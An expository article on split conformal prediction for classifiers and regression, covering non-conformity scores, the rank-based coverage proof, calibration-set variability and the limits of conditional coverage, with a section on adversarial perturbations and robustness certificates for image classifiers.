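# Split conformal prediction, its coverage guarantee, and its combination with Lipschitz robustness certificates

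## Two kinds of guarantee for a classifier's output

Split conformal prediction replaces a trained model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. It works with any model and any data distribution, provided the examples used to calibrate it and the examples it is later applied to are exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input below a stated size can move the model's output by more than a known amount. The two ideas come from different lines of research, but researchers have been combining them since 2022 because small deliberate changes to inputs can break the conformal guarantee.

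### Classifiers, confidence and data

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, say a photograph, and picks a label y from a fixed list of K classes. A neural network makes the choice by way of K raw output scores called logits, one per class, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. Logits can be any real numbers. To read them as probabilities, engineers pass them through the softmax function,

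softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

which makes every entry positive and the total equal to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest entry, here 0.67, is the model's confidence in its answer. With only two classes a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns it into a probability for one of them.

Developers fit the network's weights on training data, which are inputs with known labels. Conformal prediction also needs a calibration set, a second labelled collection that the model has never seen. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give 500 examples as a typical size. Test data are the inputs that arrive afterwards, without labels. All these examples are usually assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that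 each comes from the same probability distribution and none influences another. Successive frames of a video, unlike rolls of one die, are not i.i.d. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, a weaker condition.

Robustness certificates also need a measure of the distance between two inputs. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. The Euclidean distance between two images x and x′, written ‖x − x′‖, is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. A colour image in the common CIFAR-10 benchmark has 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 entries. If brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, shifting every entry by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, moves the image a distance of about 0.22. The perturbation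 radius ε is the largest distance an input may move.

### Why stated confidence guarantees nothing

A confidence of 0.8 looks like a promise to be right four times out of five. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote that promise down exactly. For every confidence level p, a fraction p of the predictions made at that level should be correct:

P(predicted label = true label | confidence = p) = p.

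They call this property calibration, which can confuse readers of the conformal literature, because a model that lacks the property entirely can still be used with a calibration set.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Guo and colleagues measured the mismatch by sorting predictions into 15 bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, the average gap was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network and 4.9 for an older five-layer design. The deeper network was more accurate, but it was overconfident. One likely cause is the training objective. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident,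 and it tends to do so.

That result is from 2017, and newer models err differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current vision models tend to be underconfident on familiar kinds of data and only slightly overconfident on unfamiliar data. Older models were overconfident on familiar data and extremely so on unfamiliar data. The change is an improvement, but it means that a user can't correct the errors by always lowering the model's confidence by a standard amount.

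Temperature scaling can reduce this gap with little computation. It divides all the logits by a single number, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax. This changes the confidence but not the predicted label, and it cut the 110-layer network's gap from 16.5 points to 1.3. But the method has no proven error rate, and it depends on new data resembling the held-out data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on models for geospatial images, fitting the temperature on clean images and evaluating on heavily clouded ones. One model's calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 1, went from 0.400 to 0.403. Conformal prediction also depends on similar data, but a theorem guarantees that, as long as the similarity holds, the error rate stays below the chosen level for any model and any size of calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates accordingly treat softmax outputs as a heuristic that is useful for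 building prediction sets but should not be trusted at face value.

### Adversarial perturbations

Clouds get into pictures by accident, but a person can also alter an input on purpose, and then much smaller changes are enough to cause an error. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model answer wrongly. In the best-known example, the network GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With a faint pattern of noise added, it labels the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a human sees no difference. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the images with these figures.

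The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Their method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moves every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases it. For the panda, that amount was 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to an image can have a large effect on a network's output because networks behave nearly linearly and images have many entries. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m. If each input moves by δ in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by δmn, which grows with n even when δ is fixed. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and shifts of 0.004, the score moves by about 1.2, which can easily be enough to make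 the wrong logit the largest.

Random noise of the same size as an attack mostly cancels out, so a model can handle noise well and still be vulnerable to the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images. Two networks trained on images with random noise up to the attack's size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial images, with average confidence above 97%. Training on adversarial images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

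A figure like 17.9% applies to only one attack. A better search might find harmful changes that this one missed, and Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, note that several popular defences fell to more sophisticated attacks. Ruling out every attack requires a proof, because testing can only show that the attacks tried so far have failed.

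### Coverage across examples, stability at one input

The conformal guarantee is a statement about probability. Write C(X) for the prediction set that the method returns on a test input X with true label Y, and α for the error level, the highest acceptable chance of missing the true label. Then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Split conformal prediction measures how badly the true labels in the calibration set fit their inputs, sets a cut-off from those scores, and keeps every label for the new input whose score falls within the cut-off. The probability that the resulting set contains the true label is averaged over the draws of both the calibration set and the test example, so statisticians call it marginal coverage.

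Suppose a hospital uses such a system on scans with α = 0.05. Over many scans and many possible calibration sets, at most one prediction set in twenty on average leaves out the true diagnosis. This doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular scan, and patients with one rare disease might account for most of the misses. Coverage also doesn't require a good model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates stress that it holds even for a model that fits the data extremely badly, although the sets then become large. Even a procedure that ignored the scan and returned every possible diagnosis 95% of the time and the empty set otherwise would satisfy the inequality.

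A pointwise certificate has no probability in it. For one input x and a radius ε, it is a proof that

predicted label at x′ = predicted label at x, for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The proof usually uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. It covers infinitely many altered inputs, including the one an attacker with complete knowledge of the network would pick, and it needs no assumption about where x came from.

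That condition does not involve the true label, so a certified prediction can be wrong. A classifier that labels every picture "gibbon" has a valid certificate at every input and for every radius, but it misclassifies every panda. Real classifiers have the same problem to a lesser degree. A wide margin makes a prediction hard to overturn whether or not it is correct, so if a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon by a wide margin, the certificate around that mistake may well have a large radius.

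Their assumptions also fail in different circumstances. If the hospital buys a new scanner, its images may no longer be exchangeable with the calibration set, in which case the 95% figure is no longer guaranteed. A certificate for a scan from the new machine is still valid, because it depends only on how the network behaves near that scan. But it is of little help to the doctor, because it doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right. Certificates are designed for attacks that alter the test inputs, whereas such attacks break exchangeability with a clean calibration set.

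### Origins

Conformal prediction began with *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998). Angelopoulos and Bates trace its roots further back, to Vladimir Vovk's student years in Moscow under Andrey Kolmogorov, when Vovk worked on what makes a finite sequence random. The idea of a label that fits its input badly developed from the idea of an entry that stands out from an otherwise regular sequence.

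The 1998 paper dealt with two classes and i.i.d. data, and used the support-vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on only some of the training examples, the support vectors. For each new input, the method tried both labels in turn, refitted the machine each time and used the support-vector counts to calculate an "incertitude" for that prediction. An incertitude of 0.05 meant that an error was as unlikely as winning £20 on a £1 ticket in a fair lottery. When distinguishing handwritten 2s from 7s, the method made 5 errors on 100 test digits, while the ordinary support-vector machine made 1. Gammerman and colleagues concluded that optimising confidence and optimising accuracy are somewhat different goals, and suggested keeping the ordinary machine's predictions and attaching the new confidence measure to them.

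Refitting the model for every new input is slow, and for a large neural network it is infeasible. In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002) avoided this with the split version of the method. They divided the labelled data into a proper training set, on which they fitted the model once, and a calibration set, from which they took the measurements of fit. They worked on regression, where the answer is a number and the prediction set an interval, and tested the method on Boston house prices with 99 calibration examples per run. At a nominal level of 90%, between 93.6% and 97.7% of the intervals contained the true price, depending on the type of model. Splitting leaves the model fewer examples to learn from, but Papadopoulos and colleagues judged the loss in quality small and the saving in computation massive. Vovk's co-author Glenn Shafer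 came up with the name "conformal" a year later.

For two decades this work had little to do with adversarial perturbations. Massena and colleagues credit Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) with first combining the two subjects, in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*. When Gendler and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier whose ordinary prediction sets had 90% coverage on clean images, coverage fell to about 30%. To fix this, they averaged the model's output over random noise, a technique from certification that let them limit how much a perturbation could worsen the measured fit of the true label. They then loosened the cut-off by that amount. The resulting sets were slightly larger and kept 90% coverage under attack.

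The guarantee they proved is a hybrid. If X̃ is any altered version of the test input X with ‖X̃ − X‖ ≤ ε, then

P(Y ∈ C(X̃)) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability is still an average over calibration sets and test examples, as in ordinary conformal prediction, so the prediction set for any one input can omit the true label. But the inequality holds for every change to the inputs within the radius, and unlike a pointwise certificate, it concerns the true label.

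## The non-conformity score and the split conformal procedure

Split conformal prediction uses a non-conformity score s(x, y) to measure how poorly label y fits input x according to the model. For a classifier, a simple choice is one minus the model's confidence in y, so a label with confidence 0.62 scores 0.38 and one with confidence 0.02 scores 0.98.

### The procedure step by step

The user picks an error level α, holds back n labelled examples as the calibration set, and then does the following.

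1. Fit the model on the remaining labelled data and settle on a score function s.
2. For each calibration example (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), compute the score of its true label, sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the k-th score in the list, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input x, compute the score of every possible label and return the prediction set C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

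The first three steps happen only once. After that, each new input requires one pass through the model and K comparisons with q. The order of the steps matters because the calibration labels may not be used to fit the model or choose the score, as Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) state in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*. Trying several scores on the calibration set and keeping the one that gives the smallest sets would break this condition.

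Here is a small example, whose numbers later sections reuse. The calibration set has 19 images, and their sorted scores are

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.29, 0.34, 0.40, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.90.

With α = 0.1, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th score gives q = 0.71. For a test image, the network's confidences are 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for dog, 0.06 for fox and 0.02 for wolf. Each is the sigmoid of that class's own logit, so they needn't add up to 1, although here they do. The scores are 0.38, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.98, so the prediction set is {cat, dog}. The threshold is equivalent to a minimum confidence of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, which dog narrowly exceeds at 0.30.

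### Conformal p-values

A calculation that looks more like a statistical test leads to the same set. The conformal p-value of label y for input x is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores sᵢ ≥ s(x, y)) / (n + 1).

The p-value p(y) of a candidate label y is the share of scores that are at least as high as the candidate's, counting the candidate's own score. A small p-value means that the new example, if labeled y, would fit the model worse than nearly all the calibration examples. The prediction set contains every label with p(y) > α.

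| Label | Confidence | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | In the set at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.62 | 0.38 | 6 | 7/20 = 0.35 | yes |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | yes |
| fox | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | no |
| wolf | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | no |

The two forms agree. If a label's score exceeds q, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so at most n − k are as high or higher, and the label's p-value is at most (n − k + 1)/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n+1)(1−α), that fraction is at most α. Reversing these steps shows that a label with a p-value of α or less must score above q. Angelopoulos and colleagues interpret p(y) as a test of whether the calibration examples and the pair (x, y) are exchangeable. The prediction set then contains every label that the test does not reject.

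The p-values also determine the prediction set at other error levels. Dog leaves the set once α reaches 0.15, and cat leaves at 0.35, after which the set is empty. Chau and colleagues warn that p-values are not class probabilities. In this example they add up to 0.60, and fox and wolf have the same p-value because both labels score above all 19 calibration images, even though the network is three times as confident in fox. Ties can make the p-values somewhat too large, since the formula counts every calibration score that equals the label's score. Breaking ties at random removes the excess.

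### Why n + 1 instead of n

The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The formula uses n + 1 because the new example also has a score. If all n + 1 examples are exchangeable and no scores tie, the score of the new example's true label is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and the coverage guarantee follows from this. With ten calibration scores and α = 0.1, k = ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, and the new score falls at or below the tenth calibration score with probability 10/11, or about 91%. The smallest threshold that covers at least a fraction 1 − α of the calibration scores, the ⌈n(1−α)⌉-th score, can be too low. In this example it is the ninth score, and the probability is 9/11, or about 82%.

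The user can set the threshold from the calibration scores alone, even though the new score is still unknown. Angelopoulos and colleagues justify this with a short lemma, which states that the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores.

Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, describes the method as a choice from a nested family of prediction sets. Each threshold λ gives a prediction set for every input, and this set grows from empty to the full list of labels as λ rises. Calibration picks q, the smallest λ for which the share of calibration examples whose sets miss the true label is at most α − (1−α)/n. The correction makes this limit slightly stricter than α. With α = 0.1, the limit drops from 10% to 9.82% for 500 calibration examples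 and to 1/19, or 5.3%, for the 19 images above. Both 10% and 5.3% allow one miss out of 19, so the naive rule gives the same q in that example.

The formula also determines how much calibration data a given error level needs. If α is below 1/(n+1), then k = n + 1, which is more than the number of calibration scores. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, then set the threshold to infinity, so the prediction set is the whole label space. Massena and colleagues instead treat such values of α as outside the method's range. With 19 calibration images, the new score has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding all the others, and the calibration scores don't limit how large it can be. No finite threshold taken from them can therefore guarantee an error rate below 5%. An error level of 1% needs at least 99 calibration examples, and 0.1% needs 999.

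### Scores for classification

The coverage guarantee holds for any model and any score function, but a good score makes the prediction sets small and informative. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. Only the order of the scores matters, so applying a strictly increasing function to all of them, such as doubling, leaves every prediction set unchanged.

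One minus the confidence in the label is called the LAC score, after the "least ambiguous" classifiers that Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) studied in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*. They proved that if the true probability p(y | x) of every label were known, then, ties aside, keeping every label with p(y | x) above one fixed cut-off would give the smallest average set size among all rules with coverage of at least 1 − α. Each label added to a set increases its size by one and the chance of coverage by p(y | x), so keeping the most probable labels, whichever inputs they belong to, reaches the required coverage with the fewest labels. A real network only estimates these probabilities, and poor estimates can make LAC sets larger than necessary.

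The confidence in LAC can come from a softmax or a sigmoid. On CIFAR-10, with a 50-layer network and α = 0.1, Massena and colleagues found that prediction sets averaged 1.088 labels with the softmax and 1.144 with the sigmoid. They still use the sigmoid because it gave smaller sets in their tests on perturbed inputs.

A single threshold can produce an empty prediction set for a hard input. Suppose the network in the example gives each of the four labels a confidence of 0.25. All four then score 0.75, above the threshold of 0.71, so the prediction set is empty, although a user would expect a large set for such an image. Sadinle and colleagues suggest either filling empty sets with an ordinary classifier's answer or gradually lowering the confidence cut-offs until no set is empty. Angelopoulos and Bates also note that LAC tends to miss the true label too often in hard groups of inputs and to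 cover easy groups more than necessary.

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, designed a score to reduce this imbalance, now known as adaptive prediction sets (APS). They began with an ideal case in which the class probabilities are exactly right. The user could then add labels from most to least probable and stop once the total reached 1 − α. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the 90% set would contain the first two labels. Since a real model's probabilities are only estimates, calibration has to find the total at which to stop. The APS score of a label is accordingly its own confidence plus the confidences of all labels ranked above it:

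s(x, y) = f₍₁₎(x) + f₍₂₎(x) + … + f₍ᵣ₎(x),

where f₍₁₎(x) is the largest confidence, f₍₂₎(x) the next largest, and r is the rank of y. For the test image, cat scores 0.62, dog 0.92, fox 0.98 and wolf 1.00. The threshold of 0.71 doesn't apply to these numbers, because a new score function requires new calibration scores.

Adding whole labels can overshoot the target. If the most probable label has probability 0.6 and the user wants only 50% coverage, including that label gives 60%. The ideal rule corrects this by returning the empty set one time in six, and the original APS score includes a similar random step. Many users leave out the randomness, and Angelopoulos and Bates also keep the label at which the total crosses q, so that no set is empty.

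Romano and colleagues compared APS with a single cut-off on confidence in simulations with ten classes and α = 0.1. They measured coverage in the part of the input space where it was lowest. APS stayed close to 90% there when a support-vector classifier supplied the probabilities, while the single cut-off fell well below 90% even with the true probabilities. With estimated probabilities, the APS sets were only slightly larger than those from the single cut-off.

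### Scores for regression

In regression, the simplest score is the absolute residual, s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. The values of y that score at most q form the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. Its width is 2q for every input, so it is too wide where the data are predictable and too narrow where they are noisy. Dividing the residual by an estimate σ(x) of the local noise gives the interval f(x) ± qσ(x), which is wider where the estimated noise is larger but still symmetric about the prediction.

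Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, removed the symmetry as well. They trained a model to predict a lower and an upper quantile of y for each input, for instance the values that y falls below 5% and 95% of the time. The training loss for the 95% quantile penalises an estimate 19 times as heavily for being one unit too low as for being one unit too high, which pushes the estimate up to the right level. The two quantiles, l(x) and u(x), already form an interval, but it has no guarantee, and Romano and colleagues found that neural networks' intervals can cover far less than they should. The score measures how far y lies outside the interval:

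s(x, y) = max{l(x) − y, y − u(x)}.

If the model predicts an interval from 10 to 20, a true value of 23 scores 3, and a true value of 14 scores −4 because it is inside the interval, 4 units from the nearer end. The final interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q, which widens the predicted intervals if they were too narrow (positive q) and shrinks them if they were too wide (negative q). On simulated data with uneven noise and a target of 90%, the absolute residual gave intervals of length 2.91. The average length was 2.86 with the scaled residual and 1.99 with conformalized quantile regression. All three methods covered between 91% and 92% of the test values.

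### Full conformal prediction

The threshold is computed from held-out data because a model fits its training examples better than new ones. Scores on the training data would be too low, and so would a threshold taken from them. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals built from training scores can cover far less than the stated level. The split does leave less data for training, which could make the model worse.

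The original method, now called full conformal prediction, refits the model for every candidate label y. Before each refit, the user adds the pair (x, y) to the labelled data. The user then computes all n + 1 scores with the refitted model and keeps y if its p-value is above α. This solves the problem because, when y is the true label, the model has trained on the new example just as it has on the others, so the new example's score is comparable with theirs. Full conformal prediction is also called "transductive" and split conformal prediction "inductive", as *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes.

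With ten classes and 10,000 test images, full conformal prediction takes 100,000 training runs, whereas the split version takes one. In regression, the full version has infinitely many candidate values to test, so users usually try a fine grid, although some models, such as linear regression, have shortcuts. The full version also requires a training method that ignores the order of the examples. The split version doesn't, and it works with a network that somebody else has already trained.

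In return, full conformal prediction makes better use of the data. With 1,000 labelled examples, it uses all of them both to fit the model and to set the threshold. An even split leaves 500 for each purpose, and the less accurate model tends to produce larger sets. Lei and colleagues suggest that a complex model may benefit from a larger share for training. They considered making N different splits, running each at the stricter level α/N, and keeping only the values that appear in all N intervals. They proved that under fairly general conditions this eventually gives wider intervals than a single split, so they recommend splitting once.

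A compromise called CV+ divides the data into several parts and, for each part, trains a model on all the others. Every example then contributes to training and also receives a score from a model that was not trained on it. However, CV+ requires several training runs, and its coverage guarantee is weaker. For the APS score, Romano and colleagues could guarantee coverage of only about 1 − 2α, or 80% when the user asks for 90%, although coverage in their experiments was typically at least 1 − α.

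## Marginal coverage and what its probability averages over

Suppose the user of split conformal prediction fixed the score function before looking at the calibration data, and the n calibration examples and the test example (X, Y) are exchangeable. Then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

If, in addition, no two scores are ever equal, then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n+1) < 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

Here k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is again the rank of the calibration score used as the threshold q. The theorem guarantees marginal coverage, which is weaker than coverage conditional on the user's calibration set or on a particular input. Coverage conditional on the calibration set holds approximately under a slightly stronger assumption, but no useful method can guarantee coverage conditional on the input for every data distribution.

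### The proof by ranks

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the test example's true label. The user can't compute Sₙ₊₁, but the proof only requires that it exists. All n + 1 scores come from applying the same fixed function to exchangeable examples, so the scores are exchangeable too.

Assume first that there are no ties, so that when the n + 1 scores are sorted from smallest to largest, exactly one is in each position r. Because the scores are exchangeable, each has the same probability of being in position r. These n + 1 probabilities add up to 1, so each is 1/(n+1). This holds for every r, so the test score is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions.

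The prediction set contains the true label when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, which happens exactly when the test score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. The probability of this is k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, it is at least that number and exceeds it by less than 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds. With the 19 calibration images of the earlier example, coverage is 18/20, or 90%. With 1,000 images, k is 901 and coverage is 901/1,001, or 90.01%.

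Ties can only raise coverage. If some scores are equal, at least k of the n + 1 scores are no larger than the k-th smallest value, so the test score is still one of them with probability at least k/(n+1). But the upper bound can fail, so Angelopoulos and colleagues add to it the probability that the test score equals some calibration score. In an extreme case, if the score function returns 1 for every input and label, then q is 1, every set contains all the labels, and coverage is 100% for any α.

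### Distribution-free, finite-sample, and indifferent to the model

Hulsman explains two terms that papers routinely apply to this theorem. The theorem is distribution-free because it holds for every joint distribution of inputs and labels, and finite-sample because it holds for every n, including 19, not only as n goes to infinity. It still requires exchangeability.

The textbook prediction interval for linear regression also has exact coverage for a finite sample, even at each individual input. But it assumes that the label is a linear function of the input plus normally distributed noise with constant variance. If that assumption is false, the stated coverage can be wrong by any amount.

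The proof above assumes nothing about the model except that it was not fitted to the calibration examples. A bad model gives the true labels bad scores on both the calibration set and new inputs, so the threshold rises and the sets grow until they reach the promised coverage. Suppose a ten-class classifier is so bad that its scores are effectively random numbers between 0 and 1. With plenty of calibration data and α = 0.1, the threshold ends up near 0.9 and each label has a 90% chance of inclusion. The sets have the promised coverage, but they are nearly worthless because they contain nine of the ten labels on average.

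The coverage guarantee has a known converse, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof of it. Any procedure whose sets have coverage of at least 1 − α for every exchangeable distribution is a conformal procedure for some score, although possibly one that recomputes the scores for each candidate label. Someone who wants smaller sets with the same guarantee therefore has to find a better score.

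### Coverage for the calibration set actually drawn

The theorem's coverage probability is an average over calibration sets, but a hospital calibrates once and then applies the same threshold to thousands of scans. If its calibration images happened to be unusually easy, the threshold is too low for all of those scans.

This makes the misses dependent. In the 19-image example, the set for the first test image has a 90% chance of containing the true label. If it misses, the chance for the second image drops to 18/21, or 86%, because a miss is evidence that the threshold is low. With 1,000 calibration images, the same miss lowers the chance only to 89.9%.

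For i.i.d. data and continuous scores, the exact distribution of the true coverage is known. Replace each score by its percentile in the full population of scores, written as a number between 0 and 1. These percentiles are independent and uniformly distributed, whatever the model and the data. The true coverage of a given calibration set is the share of the population that scores at most q, which is simply the percentile of q. It is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, and this quantity has the distribution

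Beta(k, n + 1 − k),

with mean k/(n+1). Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calls the distribution universal because only n and α determine it. If scores can tie, coverage is at least as good as this.

In the 19-image example the distribution is Beta(18, 2), and its tail is easy to work out by hand. The true coverage is below 80% exactly when the 18th smallest percentile is below 0.8, or in other words when at least 18 of the 19 calibration scores fall in the lower 80% of the population. The probability of that is

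19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.068 + 0.014 ≈ 0.083.

If many hospitals each calibrated on 19 images with a 90% coverage target, about one in twelve would have true coverage below 80% for as long as it kept its threshold.

| | n = 19 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of true coverage | Beta(18, 2) | Beta(901, 100) |
| Standard deviation | 6.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Chance that it is below 90% | 42% | 48% |
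| Chance that it is below 88% | 32% | 2% |
| Chance that it is below 80% | 8% | practically zero |

Close to half of all calibration sets give coverage below the nominal 90%, even when they are large, but larger sets make the shortfall smaller. The standard deviation of the coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. Marques F. calculates that a user needs 128 calibration examples for the true coverage to lie within 5 points of a 90% target with 95% probability. Getting within 1 point takes 3,448, and getting within half a point takes 13,821.

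Testing on a limited number of new examples adds more noise. The number of covered examples in a batch has a Beta-Binomial distribution, which reflects the randomness of both the calibration set and the batch. With 1,000 calibration images and a batch of 100, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of 3.1 points, nearly all of it due to the small batch. Observed coverage of 86% is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

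### A guarantee for most calibration sets

A user who can't accept a coin toss on whether the true coverage reaches 90% can raise the threshold. Choose a small probability δ, and take the smallest k for which

P(Beta(k, n + 1 − k) < 1 − α) ≤ δ.

Using the k-th smallest score as the threshold then gives a true coverage of at least 1 − α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. With n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.1, k rises from 901 to 913, which raises the average coverage only to 91.2%.

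This guarantee is harder to meet with a small calibration set. With 19 images, even the largest score is too low a threshold, because all 19 scores fall in the lower 90% of the population with probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, which is more than δ. A finite threshold requires at least 22 images. If the hospital accepts 80% coverage, however, its existing threshold of 0.71 is high enough, since the chance that coverage falls below 80% is 8.3%.

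Statisticians have studied sets with this two-part guarantee since the 1940s under the name "tolerance regions". Hulsman notes that the two-part guarantee implies a marginal guarantee. If coverage is at least 1 − α with probability 1 − δ, average coverage is at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), or 81% in the example. This general bound is pessimistic for split conformal prediction, whose average coverage in the example is 91.2%.

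The Beta result needs more than exchangeability of the n + 1 examples. For example, if 19 images are drawn at random for calibration from a fixed set of 20 with different scores, and the remaining image is used for testing, the 20 images are exchangeable and marginal coverage is 90%. But the 19 calibration images determine the test image, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0 or 100%, and it is 0 for one draw in ten. This can't happen with i.i.d. data, because the calibration set then carries no information about which example comes next. Marques F. obtains the Beta distribution from exchangeability, but for the long-run share of covered examples in an infinite exchangeable sequence, while this example has only one test image.

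Full conformal prediction has no such guarantee, even with i.i.d. data. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which coverage on future examples is zero for roughly a share α of training sets, while the marginal guarantee still holds. Nobody would use this score in practice, but it shows that proving such a guarantee for the full version would require assumptions about the score, whereas the split version needs none.

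### Coverage for the particular input

A large calibration set fixes the problem of an unlucky draw. It does nothing about differences between inputs. Suppose the hospital now has ample calibration data and a true coverage of 90%, and that a tenth of its scans are of children. The network saw few children in training, so the true diagnosis tends to score worse on their scans. Adults supply nine tenths of the calibration scores and mostly determine the threshold. Out of 1,000 scans, the numbers could look like this:

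| | Scans | Sets with the true diagnosis | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Adults | 900 | 840 | 93.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

This table is consistent with the theorem, but telling a parent that the system is 90% reliable would be misleading. The 90% figure can also be misleading for groups that the method itself creates, such as inputs whose prediction sets contain a single label.

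Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as enough of the older patients made up for it. What a patient wants is conditional coverage,

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x,

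where the input stays fixed and the probability concerns only the label and the calibration set.

Marginal coverage limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. If the chance of a miss averages at most 10% over all inputs, it can't be above 40% for more than a quarter of them, since that quarter alone would push the average over 10%. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, states more generally that for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs has coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.25, at least 75% of inputs have coverage of at least 60%. The bound assumes nothing about the data beyond marginal coverage, but it weakens quickly as δ shrinks. At δ = 0.1 it falls to 0%, so one input in ten could have no coverage at all.

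### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can give useful conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues show that a method with conditional coverage for every distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. Tibshirani and colleagues extend this to classification with K possible labels, where the expected size of the prediction set at such an input is at least (1 − α)K. With ten labels and α = 0.1, the set must contain at least nine labels on average.

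The result assumes that the guarantee holds for every distribution, with a finite amount of calibration data, and at every input x in the range of the data. It also assumes that x has probability zero, as any exact value of a continuous measurement does.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by slightly contaminating the data. Fix an input x and any label y, however implausible. Let P be the true distribution, and let P′ be a distribution that returns the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from P. Since x practically never occurs under P, it always comes with the label y under P′. If a method has conditional coverage for every distribution, then under P′ its set C(x) must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.

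But a calibration set from P′ almost never contains the planted pair. With n = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, 99.9% of calibration sets show no trace of it and look exactly like data from P. The set C(x) depends only on x and the calibration data, so it must contain y nearly as often under P:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α − nε.

Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the last term disappears, and since y was arbitrary, the same bound holds for every label. Each of the ten classes is therefore in C(x) at least 90% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the scan and returning all ten labels 90% of the time.

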